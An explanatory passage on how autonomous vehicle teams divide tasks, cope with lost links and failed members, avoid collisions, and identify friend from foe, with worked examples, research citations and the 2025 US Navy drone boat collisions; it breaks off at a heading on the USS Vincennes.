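| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle 1** | 10 | 9 |
| **Vehicle 2** | 9 | 1 |

Vehicle 1 can search either area well, but vehicle 2 is almost useless in B, perhaps because B is at the edge of its range. Sending vehicle 1 to A and vehicle 2 to B gives 10 + 1 = 11. Swapping them gives 9 + 9 = 18, the highest possible total.

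The problem gets much harder when each vehicle can do several tasks, because the distance to a task then depends on which task the vehicle did before it. There are about 4 × 10²¹ ways to divide twenty search areas among four aircraft and put each aircraft's areas in order, far too many to check one by one. The scores also have to reflect the team's goal. A team looking for an injured person should keep its longest route short so that it finishes early, while a team that is short of fuel should keep the total distance down, even if one vehicle does most of the flying.

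### Central solver, auction or fixed order

A central solver collects the scores from all *n* vehicles and sends each one its orders, which takes about 2*n* messages. When each vehicle does one task, the standard Hungarian method finds the best assignment quickly, even for a large team. When each vehicle has a route of several tasks, the solver can usually find only a good plan, not necessarily the best one.

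In an auction, each vehicle calculates its own scores and bids them. Both vehicles in the example bid for A, vehicle 1 wins by 10 to 9, and vehicle 2 has to take B. The team's total is 11, or 61 per cent of the optimum. The bid of 10 reflects vehicle 1's score in A but not the fact that it would lose only 1 point by going to B. If each vehicle bid the difference between its best and second-best scores, vehicle 2 would win A by 8 to 1 and the team would reach 18. Auctions of this type can find the optimum when each vehicle does one task, but they may need many rounds of bidding and therefore more messages.

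With a fixed order, the vehicles choose one after another. The total is 11 if vehicle 1 chooses first and 18 if vehicle 2 does, so the quality of the result depends on an order that someone set in advance. The vehicles need no messages if they share a ranked list of jobs and each takes the job that matches its place in the order. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist, gives the British Brimstone missile as an early example. In a salvo, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on.

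| Method | Total in the example | Messages | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central solver | 18 | About 2*n* for each plan | Replaces a lost vehicle, but cannot send new orders over a broken link |
| Auction by score | 11 | Several rounds between neighbours | The others bid again, but a broken link can cause duplicates |
| Fixed order | 11 or 18 | None, if all have the same list | The job stays undone unless another vehicle notices |

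A team can also prevent duplicates more simply by having each vehicle announce the task it has taken. However, *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) points out that this does not ensure that the most suitable vehicle gets the task.

### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

The best-known method for dividing tasks without a central computer comes from Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. It combines an auction with consensus, here on the highest bid for each task. A bundle is a vehicle's list of tasks. Each vehicle also keeps a table with the highest bid it knows of for every task and the vehicle that made it. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

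1. **Build the list.** The vehicle calculates how much each task would add to the value of its current list. It ignores any task for which it cannot beat the highest known bid, adds the best of the others and enters its bid in the table. It continues until the list is full or no task is worth adding.
2. **Share the bids.** The vehicle sends its table to its neighbours.
3. **Give up lost tasks.** The vehicle compares its table with those it has received and keeps the higher bid for each task. If another vehicle has outbid it, it removes that task from its list, along with every task it added later.

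A vehicle that loses a task must also drop the tasks it added after it, because its bids for them are out of date. Suppose a vehicle has added P, Q and R to its list in that order. It bid only 4 for R because it expected to have little battery left after P and Q. If it loses Q, it can search R for longer, and R may now be worth 7 to it. It therefore drops R and bids again.

In the example, each vehicle can take one task. Vehicle 1 bids 10 for A and vehicle 2 bids 9. After they exchange tables, vehicle 2 records vehicle 1 as the winner and drops A. In the next round, vehicle 2 bids 1 for B. Vehicle 1 could outbid it with 9, but its list is already full with A, so vehicle 2 keeps B. The next exchange changes nothing, and the bidding ends with winning bids that total 11.

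Repeated messages do no harm here, although they can badly distort an average of sensor reports. If vehicle 2 receives the bid of 10 by two different routes, the highest bid is still 10. The vehicles don't need identical maps either. Poor information can send the wrong vehicle to a task, but Choi and colleagues showed that the bidding still ends without conflicts when vehicles calculate their scores from different information, because they only have to compare the bids.

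If the network stays connected and the vehicles exchange tables in regular rounds, the bidding takes at most as many rounds as the number of tasks the team can take on multiplied by the largest number of links a message must cross between two vehicles. For eight tasks and four vehicles in a line, the limit is 8 × 3 = 24 rounds. Real vehicles rarely keep to regular rounds, so *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) presents a version for real-time use, in which vehicles process messages as they arrive and use timestamps to help tell new bids from old ones.

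A task that appears during the mission is harder to assign. The original algorithm discards the existing allocation and starts again, while later variants release only part of each task list.

### Why the result is at least half the optimum

Under certain conditions, the algorithm always reaches at least half the best possible score. With one task per vehicle, it gives the same result as a greedy procedure that picks the highest-scoring pairing, removes that vehicle and task, and repeats. Each pick rules out at most two pairings in the best plan, the one with the same vehicle and the one with the same task. Neither can score higher than the pick, since the procedure would otherwise have picked it first. The best plan therefore scores at most twice as much as the greedy one.

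In the example, assigning vehicle 1 to A rules out both of the 9s in the best plan. If those scores were 9.9 instead, and vehicle 2 scored nothing in B, bidding would give 10 and the best plan would give 19.8. The guarantee for this method therefore can't be raised above one half.

The same guarantee holds for longer lists if adding one task never makes another more valuable. Search areas that lie side by side can violate this condition, because a vehicle already flying to one can reach the other with almost no extra flying. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies the algorithm to satellites. Its scores also violated the condition, so it adjusted the bids to let the satellites still agree. A common adjustment is to cap each new bid at the lowest bid already on the list. This prevents endless bidding, but the total may then fall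 below half the optimum. The satellites also needed too much computing time to reach agreement before the observations had to be scheduled.

The guarantee also requires that bids reach the whole team and that every system scores the tasks from the same correct information, but a team on a battlefield often can't rely on either condition.

### When the link fails and comes back

If the link between the two vehicles fails before they exchange bids, each table contains only that vehicle's own bid. Both vehicles choose A, B goes unsearched, and neither vehicle has any sign of the problem. If the search of A counts once, at the better vehicle's score, the total drops from 11 to 10. The loss is small because vehicle 2 would have achieved little in B, but in a team of ten where every vehicle prefers A, nine areas could go unsearched.

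*The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) calculates how the guarantee depends on the information each vehicle has about earlier choices. The guarantee is roughly inversely proportional to the largest number of vehicles that choose without information about one another's choices. If a team splits into two groups and all choices are shared within each group, the guarantee lies between one third and one half. If all *n* vehicles are isolated, it is 1/*n*. *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information* (Gharesifard and Smith, 2017) had already derived looser limits of the same kind.

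These are worst cases, and the typical loss is smaller. Grimsman and colleagues also give an example with four vehicles and five targets in which the best plan scores 9. Greedy choice scores 8 when each vehicle knows all the earlier choices, and 6 when two vehicles are each unaware of one earlier choice. For teams that can't share everything, they recommend equal-sized groups whose members share all their choices with each other.

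When the link returns, vehicle 2 receives the bid of 10, drops A and turns towards B. That may be a mistake if vehicle 2 has nearly finished searching A, so the software should recalculate both scores before switching tasks. A link that keeps failing and returning is worse. Suppose vehicle 2 treats vehicle 1 as lost whenever contact breaks, and the link works for one minute and fails for the next. At 20 metres per second, vehicle 2 flies 1.2 kilometres towards B, flies the same distance back towards A, then repeats this. If B is more than 1.2 kilometres away, vehicle 2 never reaches it. The switching stops only when the link settles or vehicle 1 finishes A and reports it.

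Designers can reduce task switching by making a vehicle keep a task for a minimum time, or change only if the new task is better by a clear margin. Waiting longer before declaring a silent vehicle lost also reduces switching, but it delays the response to real losses.

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured how often robots reach and keep an agreement. In simulation, four stationary robots had to divide ten targets. They counted an agreement as kept if it lasted at least ten more rounds. When every message arrived, the asynchronous bundle algorithm divided the targets without gaps or duplicates in all 100 trials and kept the agreement in 98. When half the messages were lost, it reached such a division in only 35 trials and kept it in nine of those.

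Two of the other methods reached a stable agreement in all 100 trials, even with half the messages lost. In one, each robot predicts what its neighbours will choose and checks the predictions against the messages it receives. In the other, a distributed form of the Hungarian method, every robot calculates the same assignment from the same positions and sends no bids. Lost messages could not affect this method in the test because all the robots had complete and identical data at the start. In simulated missions where robots moved and could miss reports of finished targets, teams using it averaged 1.7 repeat visits per mission.

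Unstable agreements did less damage in those missions than one might expect from the 9 out of 100, because the robots kept dividing up the remaining targets. Over the 24 conditions with impaired communication, the longest route under the bundle algorithm averaged about 10 per cent longer than under the best method. However, total travel was 43 per cent higher than under the best method for total travel, which would matter to a team with small batteries.

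Shorter task lists can help when messages are lost. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) compared limits of one to twelve tasks per list in 300 simulated missions with ten targets. When every message arrived, raising the limit from one to twelve cut total travel by 19 per cent under the bundle algorithm, because robots could plan efficient routes, but it made the longest route 46 per cent longer, because fewer robots did most of the tasks. When a quarter of the messages were lost, the limit that gave the least total travel fell from twelve to two, and keeping it at twelve added 14 per cent to the distance, probably because a robot with a long list holds on to more tasks that another robot has already claimed. A team tuned on a test range with good radio contact may therefore have the wrong settings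 for operating under jamming.

### Ranking drones by wing colour

Russia's V2U attack drones reportedly divide tasks by a fixed order, which needs no radio. According to The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which determines its rank. A red drone might have the highest-priority task and an orange one the next. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that task. A drone that loses sight of the one ranked above it may also take over that drone's task when it shouldn't, and the lower-ranked drones then move up too.

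For example, five drones might use the same rule to search five areas. Drone 3 flies into a patch of mist, loses sight of drone 2 and takes over area 2. Drone 4 sees drone 3 heading there and moves to area 3, and drone 5 then moves to area 4. Drone 2 is still searching area 2, so two drones search that area and none searches area 5. The broken link between two vehicles had the same result, but here three drones change tasks because one of them briefly couldn't see. Without a radio, drone 2 cannot correct them.

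The evidence for the markings is better than the evidence for the ranking. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites Serhii Flash, who follows the drones on Telegram. He reported that one of a group of seven over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 had colourful markings on its wings, and said the markings let the drones recognise each other. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes visual recognition as an inference that fits the drones' behaviour but cannot be confirmed. It adds that V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem, which would make some visual method more useful. Neither source describes an order of priority. The drones probably do recognise each other by sight, but the ranking rule should count only as a plausible report until someone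 publishes an analysis of the software.

### Taking over from a lost vehicle

In June 2026 the software company Tashi Network and the Indian drone company DroneVerse announced a trial of a drone team near Delhi. Business Standard reports that the drones divided a search area among themselves, and that when one had to return with a low battery, the others immediately divided its part among themselves. Each drone exchanged its state, intentions and tasks with all the others, so every drone had the whole plan.

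This account comes from the companies and omits the number of drones, how long they took to reorganise and what share of the area they searched. The simulated battlefield covered 20,000 square metres, the area of a square about 140 metres on each side, so the drones were probably close enough for good radio contact. A drone with a low battery can also announce that it is leaving, which a drone that crashes usually cannot. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the software can redistribute work, but weak evidence for the companies' broader claim that it copes with jamming. Lorenz Meier, head of the American company Auterion, likewise says that drones running its Nemyx software automatically take over a lost member's task, according to The Straits Times.

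Researchers have worked on the harder case of a vehicle that goes silent. The robots in *SLEI3D* (2026), which explore and inspect a site with limited communication, arrange to meet at set times and places. If one fails to appear within a maximum waiting time, the others treat it as lost and divide its tasks. *SLEI3D* acknowledges that the robots can overreact to a brief interruption, and proposes that each carry a backup radio network to use before the others treat it as lost.

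Once the team has declared a vehicle lost, it can change as little of the plan as possible or redo a large part of it. *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025) takes the first approach. In its simulation, four drones shared twenty tasks in an area 2.5 kilometres square, and one drone was destroyed after 50 seconds. The software added the lost drone's two unfinished tasks to the route of one survivor. The other two survivors kept their plans, but the work was then uneven, with one drone assigned seven tasks and the others four and five. Such extra work can overload a vehicle already near its limit.

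*LAEI* (2026) describes a more thorough reorganisation. When a drone stops sending its regular signals, the mothership that controls the other drones divides the region around the lost drone's goal into one cluster for each remaining drone. It then assigns the clusters so that the total flying distance is as short as possible. This should spread the work more evenly, but more drones have to change course, and the team depends on the mothership for the calculation.

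The vehicle in charge of the allocation can fail as well. *MATE-BT* (2026) tested this with a team of ground robots that fought fires and rescued victims. When the robot on escort duty failed, the software gave its job to another firefighting robot. Then the leader failed too, and the next robot in a fixed order took over. No rescue robot was left, so the new leader assigned the rescue work to the two surviving firefighting robots, while robots whose tasks were unaffected carried on. The team finished the mission in all the reported scenarios, with ten runs of each. Reallocation worked because the firefighting robots could also carry out rescues, and it would have failed if the lost robot had been the only one with the necessary equipment.

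A damaged vehicle may still be able to do part of its job. *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes temporary failures from permanent ones, and loss of sensors from loss of communication. Robots that are still in contact plan together, while an isolated robot plans for itself until it can rejoin. After a temporary failure, the whole team moves more cautiously for ten time steps, which reduces the risk of losing another member soon after. In simulation, robots using this method kept tracking their targets in situations where robots without it lost them. The researchers also tested the method on three very small drones that followed three ground robots.

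A robot that loses its radio for good gives up its tracking task and flies in circles around the danger zone. Teammates that can see the robot can work out the zone's position and size from the circle and stay away, without receiving a message. The software takes the type of failure as an input, so the robot needs another way to determine whether its radio will be jammed for a minute or is broken for good.

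## How vehicles move together without colliding

Once a team has divided its tasks, its vehicles must reach them without hitting each other. Software can hold a group in formation or steer it like a flock of birds, while separate collision-avoidance rules keep any two vehicles from getting too close. These methods work well when every vehicle has up-to-date information and follows the same rules, but they are much less reliable when a neighbour suddenly stops. In July 2025, a US Navy drone boat ran into another that had stalled.

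### Keeping formation

Suppose four unmanned ground vehicles, A to D, escort a supply convoy. They drive in a line at 20 metres per second, 50 metres apart, with A in front. Each vehicle needs a reference point for measuring its position.

The simplest reference for keeping position is a leader. If A leads, B stays 50 metres behind it, C 100 metres and D 150. The others can carry on with a gap if C drops out, but if A drops out, all three followers lose their reference at once, and a replacement has to take over and send out new distances. The followers also copy A's mistakes, such as a wrong turn. In a common variant, each vehicle follows the one directly ahead, which needs only short-range sensors, but small disturbances can then grow as they pass down the line.

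Vehicles can also measure their places from their neighbours, using the consensus rule with the planned gaps built in:

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ [(*p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ) − (*q*ⱼ − *q*ᵢ)]

Here *p* is a vehicle's actual position and *q* its planned place in the formation. If B is 60 metres behind A and only 40 metres ahead of C, the rule moves B forward to correct both errors, which disappear once it has gained 10 metres. The delay limit on consensus also applies here. If C drops out, B can still keep its distance from A, but D loses its only neighbour unless it can also receive messages from B. If C stalls but keeps transmitting, the rule pulls the others back towards it. The rule maintains only the group's shape, so at least one vehicle needs to have the route.

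The third reference is a shared point that exists only in software. It moves along the planned route at the planned speed. Each vehicle uses its own clock to calculate where the point should be and keeps a fixed distance from it, so losing any one vehicle has no effect on the others. However, the point keeps moving when a vehicle falls behind, and if two vehicles' clocks differ by one second, the gap between them is wrong by 20 metres. If the convoy stops unexpectedly, someone has to send every vehicle a new timetable.

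A formation may also have to change shape to get past obstacles. In *Distributed Swarm Trajectory Optimization for Formation Flight in Dense Environments* (2021), seven quadrotors kept a hexagon while flying between twelve cylinders, each 30 centimetres wide. Four others flew through a narrow corridor as a tetrahedron. Their software preserved the formation's proportions but let its size and direction vary, so it could turn and squeeze the tetrahedron to fit. The largest test, with ten aircraft and 380 obstacles, was simulated.

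### Lockheed Martin's drone wall

The American arms company Lockheed Martin (2026) describes a military formation that held when some of its members lost contact. Its account, dated 9 September 2026, covers a demonstration at T-REX, a US Army technology event. A ground radar detected a group of approaching drones, and a truck-mounted launcher released a second group to block them. The software calculated a position for each defending drone in a three-dimensional "wall". The drones flew there as a flock, avoiding collisions, and the software adjusted their positions as the approaching group turned or split. One operator managed the defending drones from a ground station.

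Two of the defending drones temporarily lost their connection, but the company says the wall "remained effective". The company does not say how many drones the wall had, how long the interruption lasted or how it judged effectiveness. If the wall had twenty drones and stood almost still during an interruption of a few seconds, the result is unsurprising, because a drone hovering at its last assigned place would still be roughly where it should be. In a formation moving at 20 metres per second, a drone that stopped to hover would be 100 metres out of place after five seconds.

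### Flocking

Members of a flock have no fixed places, so the others can close up when one drops out. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer-graphics researcher, animated flocks of birds with three rules, which engineers later adapted for drones:

- **Separation:** move away from any neighbour that is too close.
- **Alignment:** match the average speed and direction of the neighbours.
- **Cohesion:** move towards the neighbours' average position.

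The software weights the movement each rule produces and adds up the results. Alignment is the consensus rule applied to velocity, so late messages can make a flock swing back and forth too. A drone that falls to the ground does little harm because it stops transmitting and the others ignore it, but one that gets stuck hovering and keeps transmitting slows its neighbours. If four of a drone's five neighbours are flying at 10 metres per second and the fifth is hovering, alignment pulls the drone towards their average of 8.

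*Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) describes a flock of up to ten drones that flew outdoors without central control, despite wind, noisy data and delayed messages. The drones also tracked a target while flying in a grid, a line and a rotating ring. In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018), Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 drones. A flock's behaviour depends heavily on the weights and distances in its rules, and settings that work at low speed can cause collisions at higher speed. The team therefore used a computer search in simulation to find good settings before flying outdoors.

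Some later work aims to make flocks less dependent on shared data. The drones in *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (2020) stayed together using only vision, without exchanging positions. They flew for 30 minutes in total without a collision. When they flew around a square, they came closest to each other near the corners, where they changed direction. These results are encouraging for use under jamming, but the square was only 10 metres on each side. *Distributed Lloyd-Based algorithm for uncertainty-aware multi-robot under-canopy flocking* (2025) addresses flight beneath forest trees, where sensor readings are less certain. Larger groups are easier to test in simulation, and *Bearing-Distance Flocking with Zone-Based Interactions in Constrained Dynamic Environments* (2024) simulated a flock of 60.

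None of the three rules guarantees a safe distance. When a drone is between a wall and the rest of its flock, the push away from the wall and the pull towards it may cancel out. *Beyond Reynolds* (2020) replaces the weighted rules with constraints that a vehicle's movement has to satisfy. Collision-avoidance methods take the same approach.

### Reciprocal velocity avoidance

With this method, a vehicle works out which velocities would lead to a collision and chooses one that would not. *V-RVO* (2021) gives the definition. Let **p** be the position of a neighbour relative to the vehicle, *R* the smallest safe distance between their centres, and τ the number of seconds the software looks ahead. A relative velocity **v** is forbidden if

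|*t***v** − **p**| ≤ *R* for some time *t* between 0 and τ.

The vehicle must not choose a velocity that would bring it within distance *R* of the other vehicle during the next τ seconds if neither changed course again.

Suppose two drones 100 metres apart fly straight at each other at 10 metres per second each, and must pass with at least 10 metres between them. Their relative velocity is 20 metres per second, and the smallest safe change to it is 2 metres per second, almost all of it sideways. Each drone makes half of the change, so they move sideways in opposite directions at about 1 metre per second each.

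Halving the correction stops vehicles from repeatedly blocking each other, as two people do in a narrow corridor when both step aside, see a clear path and step back. *NH-TTC* (2019) shows the same pattern in simulation. When each vehicle made the full correction, both then turned back towards their goals, which put them on a collision course again, and they jerked from side to side until they had passed.

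In reciprocal avoidance, each vehicle makes half of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision and relies on the other to make the rest. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) notes that the method also assumes perfect knowledge of every neighbour's position, size and velocity. The collision-avoidance guarantee in *V-RVO* holds only for vehicles that can change velocity instantly, which no real boat or aircraft can do. In a crowd, there may be no velocity that avoids every neighbour.

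A vehicle can sometimes avoid a neighbour that does not react. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) explains that if only one vehicle reacts, it makes half of the needed correction, then half of what remains, and so on. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second first detects a hovering drone 100 metres ahead and corrects its course once a second. It passes at about 9.7 metres instead of the intended 10, so a slightly larger safety distance makes up the shortfall. This works only if the drone detects the obstacle early and has room to turn.

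### When a neighbour stalls or follows other rules

In the convoy, A and B both drive at 20 metres per second, so their relative velocity is zero. The method therefore predicts no collision and makes no correction, even though B is only 50 metres behind A. Suppose A stops instantly and B's information about A is always 1.5 seconds old. B covers 20 × 1.5 = 30 metres before its software registers the stop. If its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. That makes 70 metres in total, but B has only 50. Unless it can steer around A, it hits A at about 14 metres per second.

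For speed *v*, information of age *T* and braking *a*, the stopping distance is *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*). With the same brakes, it comes to:

| Age of information | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 m | 42 m |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 50 m |
| 1.5 s | 25 m | 70 m |
| 3 s | 40 m | 100 m |

If A had braked normally, it would have rolled 40 metres before stopping, and a gap of 30 metres would have been enough. Close formations rely on their members braking normally, so they are vulnerable to one that stops abruptly. Jets such as those in the formation flight that Stassis covered cannot stop in the air, so they have to turn or change height.

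Reciprocal avoidance can also fail when a neighbour keeps moving but follows different rules. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea require two powered vessels meeting head-on to turn to starboard, their right. Suppose one boat obeys them while the other uses reciprocal avoidance and turns left because it calculates that this is slightly shorter. The boats face each other, so both move towards the same side. If their sideways movements are equal, they remain on a collision course even though each has made its half of the avoidance manoeuvre.

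*AVOCADO* (2024) drops the assumption that robots share the correction equally. Each robot adjusts its share to how cooperative its neighbour appears to be, and it can make the whole correction if the neighbour does nothing. If no velocity is safe, it picks the least unsafe one. This works better with unfamiliar neighbours, but a robot needs time to observe how a neighbour behaves, and B did not have enough time.

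### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a vehicle may use up its safety margin. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit, for example the distance to an obstacle minus 10 metres. The software then allows only actions that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. As the margin gets close to zero, the permitted rate does too, so a vehicle that starts out safe stays safe.

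With γ = 0.2 per second, a vehicle with a margin of 100 metres may approach a stationary obstacle at up to 20 metres per second. The limit falls to 10 metres per second at 50 metres and to 2 metres per second at 10 metres. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an earlier version of the rule did not allow the margin to shrink at all. A vehicle 100 metres from an obstacle could never move to 99 metres, which would make most missions impossible.

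The method usually works as a filter. The vehicle's ordinary software proposes a command, and the filter changes it only as much as needed to satisfy the condition. Engineers can therefore combine the filter with a formation or flocking rule that offers no guarantee of its own.

γ must be low enough that the vehicle can brake as hard as the limit requires. Following the limit exactly means braking at γ times the current speed. If γ is 0.2, that is 4 metres per second squared at 20 metres per second. If γ is 0.5, the vehicle can stay at full speed until its margin is 40 metres, but must then brake at 10 metres per second squared, twice what the convoy vehicles can manage. The basic condition also assumes that a command immediately changes how fast the margin grows or shrinks, but braking takes time to change the speed. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers high-order versions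 for such cases, and adaptive versions that can help when a vehicle's behaviour is not fully known, for instance after its load has changed.

Engineers can build old information into *h* as well. If *D* is the distance to the vehicle in front, they can use

*h* = *D* − 1.5*v* − *v*²/10

At 20 metres per second, *h* is zero when the gap is 70 metres. If B always keeps *h* above zero, it can stop without hitting A even if A stops instantly, but the escort vehicles then have to drive at least 70 metres apart instead of 50.

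When two vehicles approach each other, the margin shrinks at their combined speed. Designers can let each vehicle use half of the permitted rate, but this again relies on an assumption about the neighbour, namely that it keeps to its half. A stalled vehicle uses none of its half, so it causes no trouble if the other vehicle detects it in time. The margin can shrink faster than permitted if a neighbour accelerates towards the vehicle, or because of wind and waves. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a vehicle subject to disturbances may leave the intended safe region but, under certain conditions, stays within a somewhat larger one. Designers therefore need to leave extra room outside the intended region.

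A recent version, *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026), checks the vehicle's predicted path as well as its current state. The whole path has to be safe and end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. For a ground vehicle, the backup could be to brake and stay put. If the vehicle finds no better plan, it can complete the last safe one and switch to the backup. The mathematics is sound, but the vehicle could still hit a stalled neighbour that its prediction omits.

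### The US Navy accidents of 2025

Two accidents off California in the summer of 2025 involved much simpler situations than a swarm. In one, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

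A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*), but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement. Avoidance software would probably have done little, since the boats were only a tow rope's length apart. A physical engine cut-off would have protected the captain against either cause.

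In July, two drone boats collided during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best. A boat built by Saronic stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix its software, a boat built by its rival BlackSea Technologies hit its starboard side, rode over the deck and landed back in the water. Video of the collision shows the BlackSea boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact. The Maritime Executive identified the Saronic boat as a Corsair and the BlackSea boat as a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), based on their appearance.

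The fullest account of the causes is a Reuters report of 20 August 2025, which TRT World carried in full. An anonymous source with direct knowledge said that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The report does not establish whether the BlackSea boat had any information that the other had stopped, or whether it was running collision-avoidance software, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether an avoidance method failed or was missing.

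After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The company supplied autonomous control software for some of the vessels and said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause suggests that officials suspected the software or its connection to the boats, but neither the company nor the Pentagon has confirmed this.

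### What the Navy has changed

The June accident led directly to a safety stand-down, a pause to review safety, and the Navy said it was adding safety procedures. Most of the later changes concern who buys and tests the boats. In September 2025 the Navy took responsibilities away from the office that had run the drone boat programme (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Navy Retools Its Unmanned Programs for Speed*, 2025). In December it put unmanned systems under a single purchasing office. Rebecca Gassler, that office's first head, told senators in April 2026 that about 20 programme offices had previously shared the work (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026).

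*Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, supports the case for reorganising because it found that unclear responsibilities had caused confusion and inefficiency. But GAO completed the audit in March 2025, before the accidents, so the single office was probably also a response to older problems. Nine months after one boat had run over another, Gassler also made the bold claim to the senators that the constraint was "no longer engineering" but the Navy's ability to adopt new technology quickly.

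The Navy soon changed the new structure. In August 2026 it created another post above it and replaced Gassler with Chris Miller as acting head, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy creates new robotic and autonomous systems DRPM* (2026). Miller's office now sets technical standards for autonomous systems, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*. The Navy announced that centre in September to train sailors and test equipment. *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the centre will test systems at sea, under stress and with degraded communications, and that the Navy will retire those that fail. This testing is the change most relevant to the accidents, provided it includes a boat that stalls in front of another.

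The Navy has kept using both types of boat. In July 2026 US forces attacked an Iranian naval base with three Corsairs, and a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). In September the Navy announced it would buy 30 larger unmanned vessels, ten of them from Saronic. *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* (Harper, 2026) reports that sea tests before the purchase assessed how well the vessels navigated under the international collision rules. The Navy called the tests successful but gave no results for individual vessels.

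Civilian rules provide few standards for judging such results. In October 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on a 2024 collision on Lake Erie, in which a motorboat travelling at about 20 knots hit an unmanned research boat that was holding its position. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the waves were three feet high and only about a foot of the research boat's hull showed above the water. Its cameras were off, and its pilot was working from home. The motorboat's driver had six decades of experience but little chance of seeing the research boat. At the time, no industry-wide standards covered collision avoidance by unmanned vessels in US waters, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). The NTSB has asked the Coast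 Guard to write some.

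## How a team tells friend from foe

A team needs to know what an object is before it escorts, reports or fires at it. Avoiding a collision doesn't require this, so collision-avoidance software can treat a teammate, a fishing boat and an intruder alike. Armed forces identify objects by combining radar measurements, coded radio signals and reports from other units, and the result can be wrong even if most of the data are right. In 1988, 2003, 2024 and twice in 2026, US or allied forces fired on aircraft they had misidentified. All five cases involved people and conventional weapons, and no public account mentions an autonomous team. The cases are therefore evidence about shared identification rather than autonomous teams, though such teams would depend on similar signals and links.

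### From detection to decision

Suppose the four ground vehicles escorting a supply convoy, A to D, detect a drone. It may belong to the convoy, to a farmer or to an opponent. A networked force goes through six steps:

1. **Detection.** A's radar picks up an object and measures its position.
2. **Track.** A's software joins successive detections into a track with a course, speed and height. It gives the track a number, say 207, which all members use to refer to the object.
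3. **Coded identification.** A sends a coded radio question. If the drone has a working transponder, a device that answers automatically, it sends back a code. This is called IFF, for "identification friend or foe".
4. **Reports over data links.** Other members send their own tracks, and friendly aircraft send their own positions. On Link 16, a military data network, aircraft do this with a message called PPLI (Precise Participant Location and Identification), as Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains. The software tries to match these reports to track 207.
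5. **Classification.** The software or an operator labels the track, for instance as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile.
6. **Decision.** A person, or software acting within limits that people have set, decides whether to ignore the object, warn it or fire.

IFF can identify friendly aircraft but not hostile ones. An aircraft may fail to reply because it is an enemy, because its transponder is broken or because the equipment that sent the query is faulty. A Mode IV reply is better evidence that an aircraft is friendly than a Mode III reply, because Mode IV is encrypted and much harder to imitate, while any aircraft, including an airliner, can send a Mode III code.

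Two team members can have different identities for the same object if the software matches their reports incorrectly. In the convoy, A gets a friendly reply from the drone and labels track 207 friendly. D's radar also detects the drone, but D's navigation is slightly off, so it places the drone 600 metres from A's track. If the software merges only tracks less than 500 metres apart, D's becomes track 208, an unknown aircraft flying beside a friendly one. Raising the limit to a kilometre removes the false track, but the software could then label a real intruder 800 metres from the drone as friendly. Old reports cause the same problem because aircraft keep moving, and a jet flying at 250 metres per second is 2.5 kilometres from its reported position after ten seconds.

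### USS Vincennes, 1988

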